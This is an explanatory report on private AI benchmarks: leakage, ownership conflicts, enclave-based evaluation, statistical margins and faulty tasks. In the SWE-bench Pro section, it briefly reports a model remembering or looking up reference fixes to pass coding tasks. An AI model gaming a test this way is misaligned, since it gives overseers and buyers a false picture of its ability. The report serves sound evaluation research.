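OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems that form the core of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns them and has access to the problems and solutions, apart from a portion held back. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. However, it needs OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else, including a rival developer or an outside auditor who wants to check them.

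Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, because their agreement required the company's permission. OpenAI gave permission shortly before announcing o3, for which it claimed a record score on the benchmark. Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but only later explained who owned the problems and who could see them. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about the arrangement. The agreement had allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch accepts that it should have done so more systematically.

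The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician. He believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on held-back problems, which it was still preparing. Epoch also had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material.

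Even if OpenAI kept that agreement, its access let it do two things that rivals could not. It could run successive versions of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raised the score, and it could see which areas of mathematics the test covered.

Epoch's remedy was a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a proper test would use problems that no one at OpenAI had seen in advance. His objection is sound, because a company that has the statements can train a model on similar topics or hire mathematicians to solve the problems. Withholding the solutions still prevents the simplest kind of leak, in which a model memorises the official answers.

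Epoch also held back some problem statements from Tier 4, a later set of research-level problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI could see before the June 2026 corrections and how its GPT-5.4 Pro did on each part.

| Part | Private problems | Statements OpenAI had | Solutions OpenAI had | Solved, solution shared with OpenAI | Solved, solution held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
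| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 25% | 55% |

Leakage would produce a gap like the one in Tiers 1–3, but Epoch says neither difference is statistically significant. With only 53 solutions held back, chance would produce a gap of ten points or more in either direction about one time in five.

In Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI had not received. GPT-5.2 Pro had shown the same pattern, solving 18% of the shared problems and 50% of the others. Both models attempted the same 48 problems, so the second result adds little to the first. The held-back problems may be easier.

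Results for other developers' models would help settle this. If a rival's model solved 25% of the shared Tier 4 problems and 55% of the others, difficulty would explain GPT-5.4 Pro's results. If it solved only 5% of the shared problems and 55% of the others, GPT-5.4 Pro's 25% would be suspiciously high.

The errors in the old version make another check possible. If a model's answer to a faulty problem matches the incorrect official answer, the model has probably either seen that answer or made the same mistake as the problem's author. If OpenAI's models matched these incorrect answers more often than rival models on the shared problems, but not on the others, that would be strong evidence of leakage. Epoch would need only its old answer key and its records of past runs to check this.

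OpenAI's servers have received all 48 FrontierMath Tier 4 problem statements, including the 20 that Epoch AI was keeping from the company. This happened because technical trouble led Epoch to run GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, as its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains.

OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the benchmark after the June update. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a newer test with no answer key to leak, because it uses problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. A program checks any proposed solution. However, the test can't distinguish between models that solve none of the problems.

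### Other owners with an interest in the result

Scale AI, which keeps the commercial part of SWE-bench Pro private, also sells training data to AI developers. Meta, which offers its own models, has owned part of the company since 2025. Scale AI's rankings can therefore affect both its customers and one of its owners. These ties aren't evidence of favouritism, but outsiders can't rule it out from the scores.

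A test's owner can favour a model without leaking anything. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 candidate questions. If the owner drops five questions that only the rival solved, the favoured model scores 63% on the remaining 95 and the rival scores 58%. Every remaining question could be correct and fair, so someone who inspected only the finished test would find nothing wrong. This can also happen by accident, as it did when Burkert and colleagues chose questions that had fooled particular models.

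The public part of SWE-bench Pro offers a partial check. If a Meta model trailed a rival there but clearly beat it on the commercial tasks, Scale AI should have to explain why. The explanation could be innocent, because the commercial tasks come from different kinds of software.

Industry bodies have similar ties. MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, owns a safety test called AILuminate. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the working group behind the test includes people from Amazon and Anthropic, which both develop models. Trask and colleagues say that outside suppliers wrote the private prompts under non-disclosure terms, and that MLCommons did not share them broadly with the working group. A list of who did see the prompts would be more useful to readers.

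### A test inside sealed hardware

In August 2026, Google and four partners announced a test that relied less on such promises. MLCommons supplied prompts, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, tested the model on them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. The non-profit OpenMined provided its PySyft software. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the method double-blind because the testers can't see the model's weights and Google can't see the prompts.

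The method uses a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment whose memory the chip encrypts. The chip creates the encryption key itself, and no software can read it, including the cloud company's. The chip also holds a secret signing key that dates from its manufacture. In a check called attestation, the chip uses this signing key to sign a digital fingerprint of the enclave's software, and anyone can compare that fingerprint with the one for the software they expect. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint.

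Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The tester prepares the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other privileges.
3. Each party asks the enclave for the signed fingerprint and checks it.
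4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each party supplies a dummy model or dummy test for the other to practise on.
5. Each party uploads its real files and code, and may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it. A program certifies that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
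7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party or parties they agreed on.

The sixth step deals with the main difficulty, which is that the model owner's code could copy the prompts and send them to the owner. Encryption hides the prompts from the cloud company but wouldn't prevent this. If the code can only do arithmetic inside the enclave, the tester can approve it without reading all of it.

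An earlier trial in 2024 used nothing confidential. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Anthropic and the British government's AI institute ran GPT-2, a model from 2019, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The 2026 pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a model that Google sells, on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had processed. They covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Leakage matters in a safety test too, because a developer who had seen the prompts could train a model to refuse those exact requests. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, and its staff graded them. The Singapore institute's prompts were meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

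Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia's 2023 measurements of the chip, not from the pilot. The greater burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. Larger models will also need many chips working together, which the pilot did not test.

### What the testers still had to take on trust

The pilot fell short of its own design in several ways. Gemini depends on proprietary code that Google could not replace with open-source functions without a large engineering effort. AVERI therefore accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code or confine it to the agreed list. Outsiders also can't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. They have to trust that the fingerprint belongs to the published source code.

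Google's position matters more, because in the pilot it was both the cloud company and the model's developer. An enclave is secure as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against its users. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so the testers still had to trust the company from which they were hiding the prompts. Isaac and colleagues' statement that Google "cannot see" the prompts is therefore a little too strong.

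Even so, the pilot was an improvement on an ordinary server, where an engineer who forgets to switch off a log can leak a test. To get a test out of the enclave, Google would have had to tamper with the system or hide something in its code. An independent cloud company and an independent verifier would remove much of the remaining doubt.

Attestation also doesn't show that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use. A developer could upload a more cautious version for a safety test or a stronger one for a mathematics test. A tester could look for this by sending the same harmless questions to the enclave and the public service and comparing the answers.

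AVERI's staff also knew that every answer they graded came from Gemini, so the test was not double-blind in the medical sense, where neither the patients nor the researchers know who received the treatment. Deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, so graders could be lenient towards a partner or, wanting to seem independent, too strict. Mixing in answers from other models and removing the models' names would reduce both risks.

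According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from leading AI companies, but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists Google among the organisation's early funders. AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report and published no score, so the pilot demonstrated a method but gave buyers no results to compare.

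Sealed hardware also can't make a bad test valid. An enclave would have protected the wrong answers in FrontierMath without correcting them. If the prompts don't resemble what people ask, or the grading rules are poor, the score will mislead even if nothing has leaked.

### Do private tests stay useful for longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They compared the best model's score on each test, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅, and turned the gap into an index:

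index = exp(−(gap / error)²)

gap = *s*₁ − *s*₅

error = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

Here *n* is the number of questions. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the expected error, so the test can hardly separate the leaders. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation in the study, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

That count depends heavily on a choice in the formula. The usual error calculation divides by *n*, but the researchers divided by its square root so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't look unsaturated merely because of their size. For a test with 400 questions and scores of 90% and 86%, the study's formula gives an index of 0.86 (high saturation on the study's scale), while the usual calculation gives 0.05 (low). When the researchers switched to the usual calculation, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five classes,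 although their order hardly changed. The study is therefore more reliable on which benchmarks are most saturated than on how many are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. They reject the hypothesis that public tests saturate faster and conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a substantial benefit from secrecy. Even if none of those four had been highly saturated, the result would not have been conclusive, because four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would include no highly saturated ones about 6% of the time.

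Saturation is also different from leakage. A test can saturate without a leak, and a leak that reaches only some of the leading models can spread their scores apart, making the test look less saturated. The study therefore doesn't contradict the main argument for private tests, which is that they prevent leaks from inflating scores.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Among tests of similar age, those written by experts were less saturated too. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the trend was modest. The researchers suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for any fixed target, even without seeing the questions, but their data can't show the cause.

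### Learning from scores alone

A contestant can exploit a hidden test's scores by keeping the luckiest of several submissions, as in the earlier example, but combining submissions works far better. Suppose the test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant writes 50 programs that make no attempt to solve them. Each program turns a question's text into "yes" or "no" by its own arbitrary but fixed rule, so it should score about 50%.

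By luck, about 23 of the programs will score above 50%, with an average of about 54%. The contestant combines these 23 into one program that answers by majority vote. Each vote is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on these questions, and the small advantages add up. The combined program will score about 66%, or about 80% if the contestant starts with 200 programs. The contestant has never seen a question, and the combined program would score about 50% on a new test.

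AI developers rarely get that many scores from an outside tester, and they don't need random programs. A developer can train two versions of a model on different mixtures of data, get each one scored, and keep the one that scores higher. After several rounds, the model suits the test's format, subjects and marking rules. Part of the gain may be real improvement, but the hidden test can no longer show how much, because the developer used it to choose the model.

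Testing models before release makes this easier. Epoch, for example, had early access to GPT-5.4. One early score does little harm, but several would let the developer choose between versions, as it can in an arena. OpenAI can also compare versions without Epoch by scoring them on the FrontierMath problems whose solutions it has.

Sealed hardware doesn't prevent this, because the result still has to leave the hardware. Test owners can save some questions for one final measurement, as ARC Prize did in its 2025 contest, and round the scores so that small changes don't show. They can also publish how many scores each developer received, which would take almost no effort.

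### What an outside audit would have to show

An auditor can check a hidden test without making it public. The quality of the questions is the easiest thing to verify. If 42% of a test's problems are faulty, an auditor who picks ten at random has less than one chance in 200 of finding all ten sound. A small independent check could have revealed FrontierMath's faulty problems long before 2026. Showing that a test is good takes more work. If 50 randomly chosen problems all turn out to be sound, the error rate is probably below about 6%. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, so a check of that size would take a lot of specialists' time.

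For a comparison between models, the auditor would also have to establish several facts about how the owner built and ran the test:

- which questions the owner rejected, and whether those decisions favoured any model
- who paid for the test, who owns it, and who has had access to which questions since when
- how the questions reached each model, and what the developer did to avoid keeping them
- whether all models had the same harness and limits, and whether customers get the same versions
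- how many scores each developer received, including unpublished ones
- whether second graders, who don't know which model wrote an answer, reach the same marks

The auditor should publish these findings with enough numbers for readers to judge them, which can be done without revealing any questions. For a test like FrontierMath, the auditor should report each model's score on the questions its developer could see and on those it couldn't, along with rival models' scores on the same two sets.

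Somebody also has to pay the auditor. Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, has suggested that audited companies could pay into a common fund, or pay but not choose their auditor. An Illinois law will require large AI developers to commission independent audits of their compliance with the law from 2028, but this doesn't oblige the owner of a private leaderboard to let anyone check its questions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Buyers who rely on private tests need a similar commitment from the tests' owners.

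## What each design costs, and how small a difference it can detect

Besides audits, a test owner has to pay to obtain questions, run the models and replace questions that leak, so the budget limits how many questions the test can have. With few questions, two models of similar ability can rank in either order by chance, even if nothing has leaked.

### Where the money goes

| Expense | Post-cutoff test | Arena | Private test set |
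|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining questions | Software collects new bug reports, problems or papers | Users write them | Experts write them, or the owner buys unpublished material |
| Checking | Every new batch | No answer key, but the operator has to filter votes | Once, and again if errors come to light |
| Running models | Every model again on each new batch | Two answers for each vote | Each new model once, if the harness stays the same |
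| Replacing questions | Continuously | Users do this by writing new prompts | After a leak or saturation |

Running a model can cost more than paying people to do the same tasks. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists costs of $17,332 to $49,791 per run, or about $358,500 for all twelve runs. The highest-scoring run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers received $115 for a session in which they tried about nine games, or about $13 a game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

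Lowering the reasoning setting didn't save money. In the standard harness, the run with reasoning switched off cost almost twice as much as the run at maximum effort and scored more than 27 points lower. In June 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and all twelve of these runs exceeded that limit.

Other tests are much cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, costs $4 per task on a collection of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). At that price, running 100 tasks five times would cost $2,000 per model, so a post-cutoff test comparing ten such models would cost $20,000 for each new batch of 100 tasks.

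Checking the questions takes people's time. About 500 members of the public tried the ARC-AGI-3 games before launch. If each attended one session, their basic fees totaled about $57,500. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* reports that between two and ten people attempted each task and at least two solved it. Before the owner hides a task, trials like these show that it has a solution.

A test may need replacing sooner than planned. ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ARC Prize aims to launch a successor in the first quarter of 2027. Developers face the same problem with their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a new version of a hacking test, which the company built from software vulnerabilities of the previous three months because it worried that the model had seen older ones.

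Much of the money comes from companies with a stake in the results, such as OpenAI, Scale AI and the developers that buy Arena's evaluations. A team without such a backer may have to pause, as MathArena did in July 2026.

### The margin on one score

A test's questions are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked, so a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to measure this uncertainty. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

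standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For 100 fresh tasks and a score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 points, and the margin is about 10. The model's true success rate on tasks of this kind could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The margin is smaller near the ends of the scale, at about 6 points for a score of 90%.

Because *n* is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. A post-cutoff test that gains 50 tasks a month therefore needs four months, or 200 tasks, to halve the margin it had after one month. By then, the oldest tasks may be unusable because new models have later training cutoffs.

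The formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Miller shows that the true standard error can be three times as large as the formula gives when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Coding tasks may have the same problem. The 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro come from only 11 projects, and a model that knows one project well may do better on all of that project's tasks.

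Standard errors are also often miscalculated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical testing software are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the true margins of error would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Suppose models A and B both score about 50%, each on its own set of 100 tasks. Both scores are uncertain, so the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. If both models attempt the same 100 tasks, a hard batch lowers both scores, and only the tasks that one model passes and the other fails affect the difference. If there are 20 such tasks, the standard error of the difference is about √20/100, or 4.5 points, and the margin of error is about 9 points.

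If A alone solves 15 of those 20 tasks and B alone solves the other five, A leads by ten points, which is just enough to rule out equal ability at the 95% level. With a split of 14 to six, the lead would be eight points and could be due to chance.

| Tasks | Margin on one score of 50% | Margin on a difference, separate tasks | Margin on a difference, same tasks, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
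| 50 | 14 points | 20 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 14 points | 9 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 6.2 points | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 4.4 points | 2.8 points |

A disagreement rate of 20% is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that on most tests the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as for a single score. If both models score 50%, this implies they disagree on about a quarter of the questions.

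To use this method, readers need to know how many tasks each model solved that the other didn't, and a leaderboard that lists only average scores doesn't include those counts. The owner of a private test could publish both counts for each pair of models without revealing any questions.

### Repeating runs or adding tasks

Part of the uncertainty comes from variation between a model's own runs. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, notes that a model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Wang found that when models are compared on the same questions, this variation usually matters more than the choice of questions.

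Wang calculates that on HumanEval's 164 questions, two typical models scoring about 50% must be 11 points apart for the difference to be significant if testers run each model once and compare only the overall scores. Pairing the results, which means comparing the models question by question, reduces that to 8 points. Pairing and averaging several runs of each model reduces it to between 2 and 4.

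New tasks are better than repeats if the tester can get them. In one of Miller's examples, where the models' answers vary a lot from run to run, his formula gives a margin of about 13 points on the difference with 100 shared tasks and one run each. Running every task five times reduces the margin to about 8 points, while running 500 different tasks once each, which takes the same 500 runs, reduces it to about 6. SWE-rebench's five runs per task therefore make sense for a test that gets only about 50 new tasks a month, but no number of repeats can remove the uncertainty from having so few tasks.

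Even if one model is truly better by exactly the margin, a test will show a significant lead only about half the time. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes about 970 questions, even if both models answer the same questions and there is no variation between runs. He recommends at least 1,000 questions for new tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500, and ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set has 120.

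### How many votes an arena needs

The same arithmetic applies to votes. Under the rating formula, a model with a 20-point lead over another should win about 52.9% of the votes between them. Distinguishing that from 50% at the 95% level requires a margin of error of at most 2.9 percentage points, which takes about 1,160 head-to-head votes without ties. With that many votes, a true 20-point lead would be detected only about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many.

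| Lead in rating points | Expected share of votes | Votes for a margin equal to the lead | Votes to detect the lead 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 | 380 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,160 | 2,370 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,640 | 9,480 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,600 | 37,900 |

Arena can collect votes on this scale because the voters are unpaid users. If a company had its own staff compare two models, at two minutes a vote, it would need almost 80 staff hours to have a good chance of detecting a 20-point lead, and more than 1,200 for a five-point lead. Arena also needs fewer direct votes between the two models, because its regression uses each model's votes against other models.

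### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

A test with plenty of tasks can still be misleading if many of them are faulty. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because of faulty tasks, it recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 tasks. Leading models' scores on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the margin of error for a score of 80.3% is only about 3 points. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

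An automated filter checked each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the project's code ran the tests and examined why models had failed, repeating this several times for each task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the whole set.

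In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task. They formed their own opinion from the task description, the tests and the reference fix before looking at the software's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the set. The two reviews found four main kinds of fault:

- The tests are too strict and reject working solutions over details the description doesn't specify.
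- The description leaves out requirements that the tests enforce and that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer.
- The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- The description is misleading or contradicts the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project. The description specified one space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

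OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, because no engineer reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. It could also be lower, because the engineers saw only tasks that software had flagged, which may have made them readier to find faults. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is narrower than "broken" because it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass. The auditor reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

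The top score of 80.3% is hard to explain, because it means the model passed about 587 tasks, and the agents counted only 531 sound ones. Even if the model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count.

Tests that check too little can explain only some of these passes. The agents found this was the main fault in about 30 tasks, and the engineers in about 69. That leaves at least 26 passes by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', on tasks with other faults. The model could have guessed some of the missing details from the surrounding code. It could also have remembered the reference fix or looked it up, as Cursor's auditors found another model often did on this benchmark.

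OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months after making it. By then, others had also switched to SWE-bench Pro, including the Center for AI Safety, which moved its public dashboard to the benchmark to get a clearer signal of coding ability (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

### Why fresh or private tasks can have the same faults

OpenAI attributes the faults to how the benchmark's makers obtained the tasks. Programmers write issues and pull requests for colleagues who can ask questions, and write tests to check one particular change, so the descriptions and the tests don't always match.

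Using a recently fixed bug or one from a company's private code can keep the answer out of training data, but it doesn't make the bug's description match the tests. SWE-bench Pro's commercial tasks also come from project histories. SWE-rebench's automatic check of whether tests are fair agreed with people only 67% of the time.

Careful preparation helps but doesn't prevent all errors. People rewrote SWE-bench Pro's descriptions and removed unsuitable tests before its release, but about 30% of the public tasks were still broken. OpenAI now hopes experienced developers will write new tasks specifically for testing models, which would avoid the mismatch between old descriptions and old tests. New tasks can still contain errors, though. Mathematicians wrote original problems for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of them.

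Every new batch therefore needs checking, which is a particular burden for post-cutoff tests. OpenAI's engineers carried out at least 1,430 reviews, five for each of the 286 flagged tasks. If each review takes an hour and costs $100, the total is at least $143,000. For a test that adds 50 tasks a month, five reviews of every task would cost $25,000 a month. Reviewing only the tasks flagged by an automated filter would cost about $10,000 a month, if the filter flagged the same share as in SWE-bench Pro, or about 20 tasks. The owner would still have to finish the reviews before newer models made the tasks too old to use.

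Faulty tasks also make a test less sensitive. If 30% of the tasks are impossible, a ten-point difference between two models on the remaining tasks shrinks to seven points in the overall score.

### Publishing an audit trail with every score

OpenAI published its overall findings but not a verdict on each task, so nobody else can drop the broken tasks and recalculate the ranking. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, proposes a rule to prevent this: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with:

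- an account of how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed
- the hidden requirements that the tests assume, such as particular function names
- the steps taken to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark.

Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported a score of 73.1% on its own Expert-SWE benchmark without giving results for other companies' models or explaining how it had vetted the tasks. Developers already disclose some problems in footnotes, but these don't let readers correct the scores. OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro in its GPT-5.5 announcement, and Anthropic did the same for several coding tests when it released Claude Opus 4.7.

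The second score would be the most useful part for comparing models. If A leads B on all 731 tasks but trails on the 500 or so sound ones, a buyer should ignore A's lead on the full set. The list of hidden requirements is harder to publish for a private test, because a missing function name can reveal part of the answer. The test's owner could instead publish the number of tasks with each kind of fault and every model's score with the faulty tasks removed. Owners of post-cutoff tests can release everything once a batch has expired.

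### When the harness matters more than leakage

An audit trail should also describe the harness, because changing it can change a score by more than most estimates of leakage. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using an adapted harness, but it scored only 70.3% in ARC Prize's standard one. The table combines figures from Faisal with Claude Fable 5.2's score from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness but presumably refers to the adapted one.

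| Model | Adapted harness | Standard harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% | 29.7 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% | 16.5 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% | 47.7 points |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points in the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the adapted one. For comparison, the before-and-after evidence from LiveCodeBench suggested that leakage raised GPT-4o's score by about nine points.

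The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness used in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

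OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because its own products do. ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both positions are reasonable because the harnesses measure different things. The standard harness measures how well a model performs when it has to choose what to write down, while the adapted one is closer to what a customer gets from the developer's own tools.

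Since September, ARC Prize has reported results from both the standard and adapted harnesses and labelled them. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting mattered much more in the standard harness, where its score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. In the adapted harness, it rose only from 98.0% to 98.6%. A buyer who plans to run a model at low effort would learn very little from a maximum-effort score in the standard harness.
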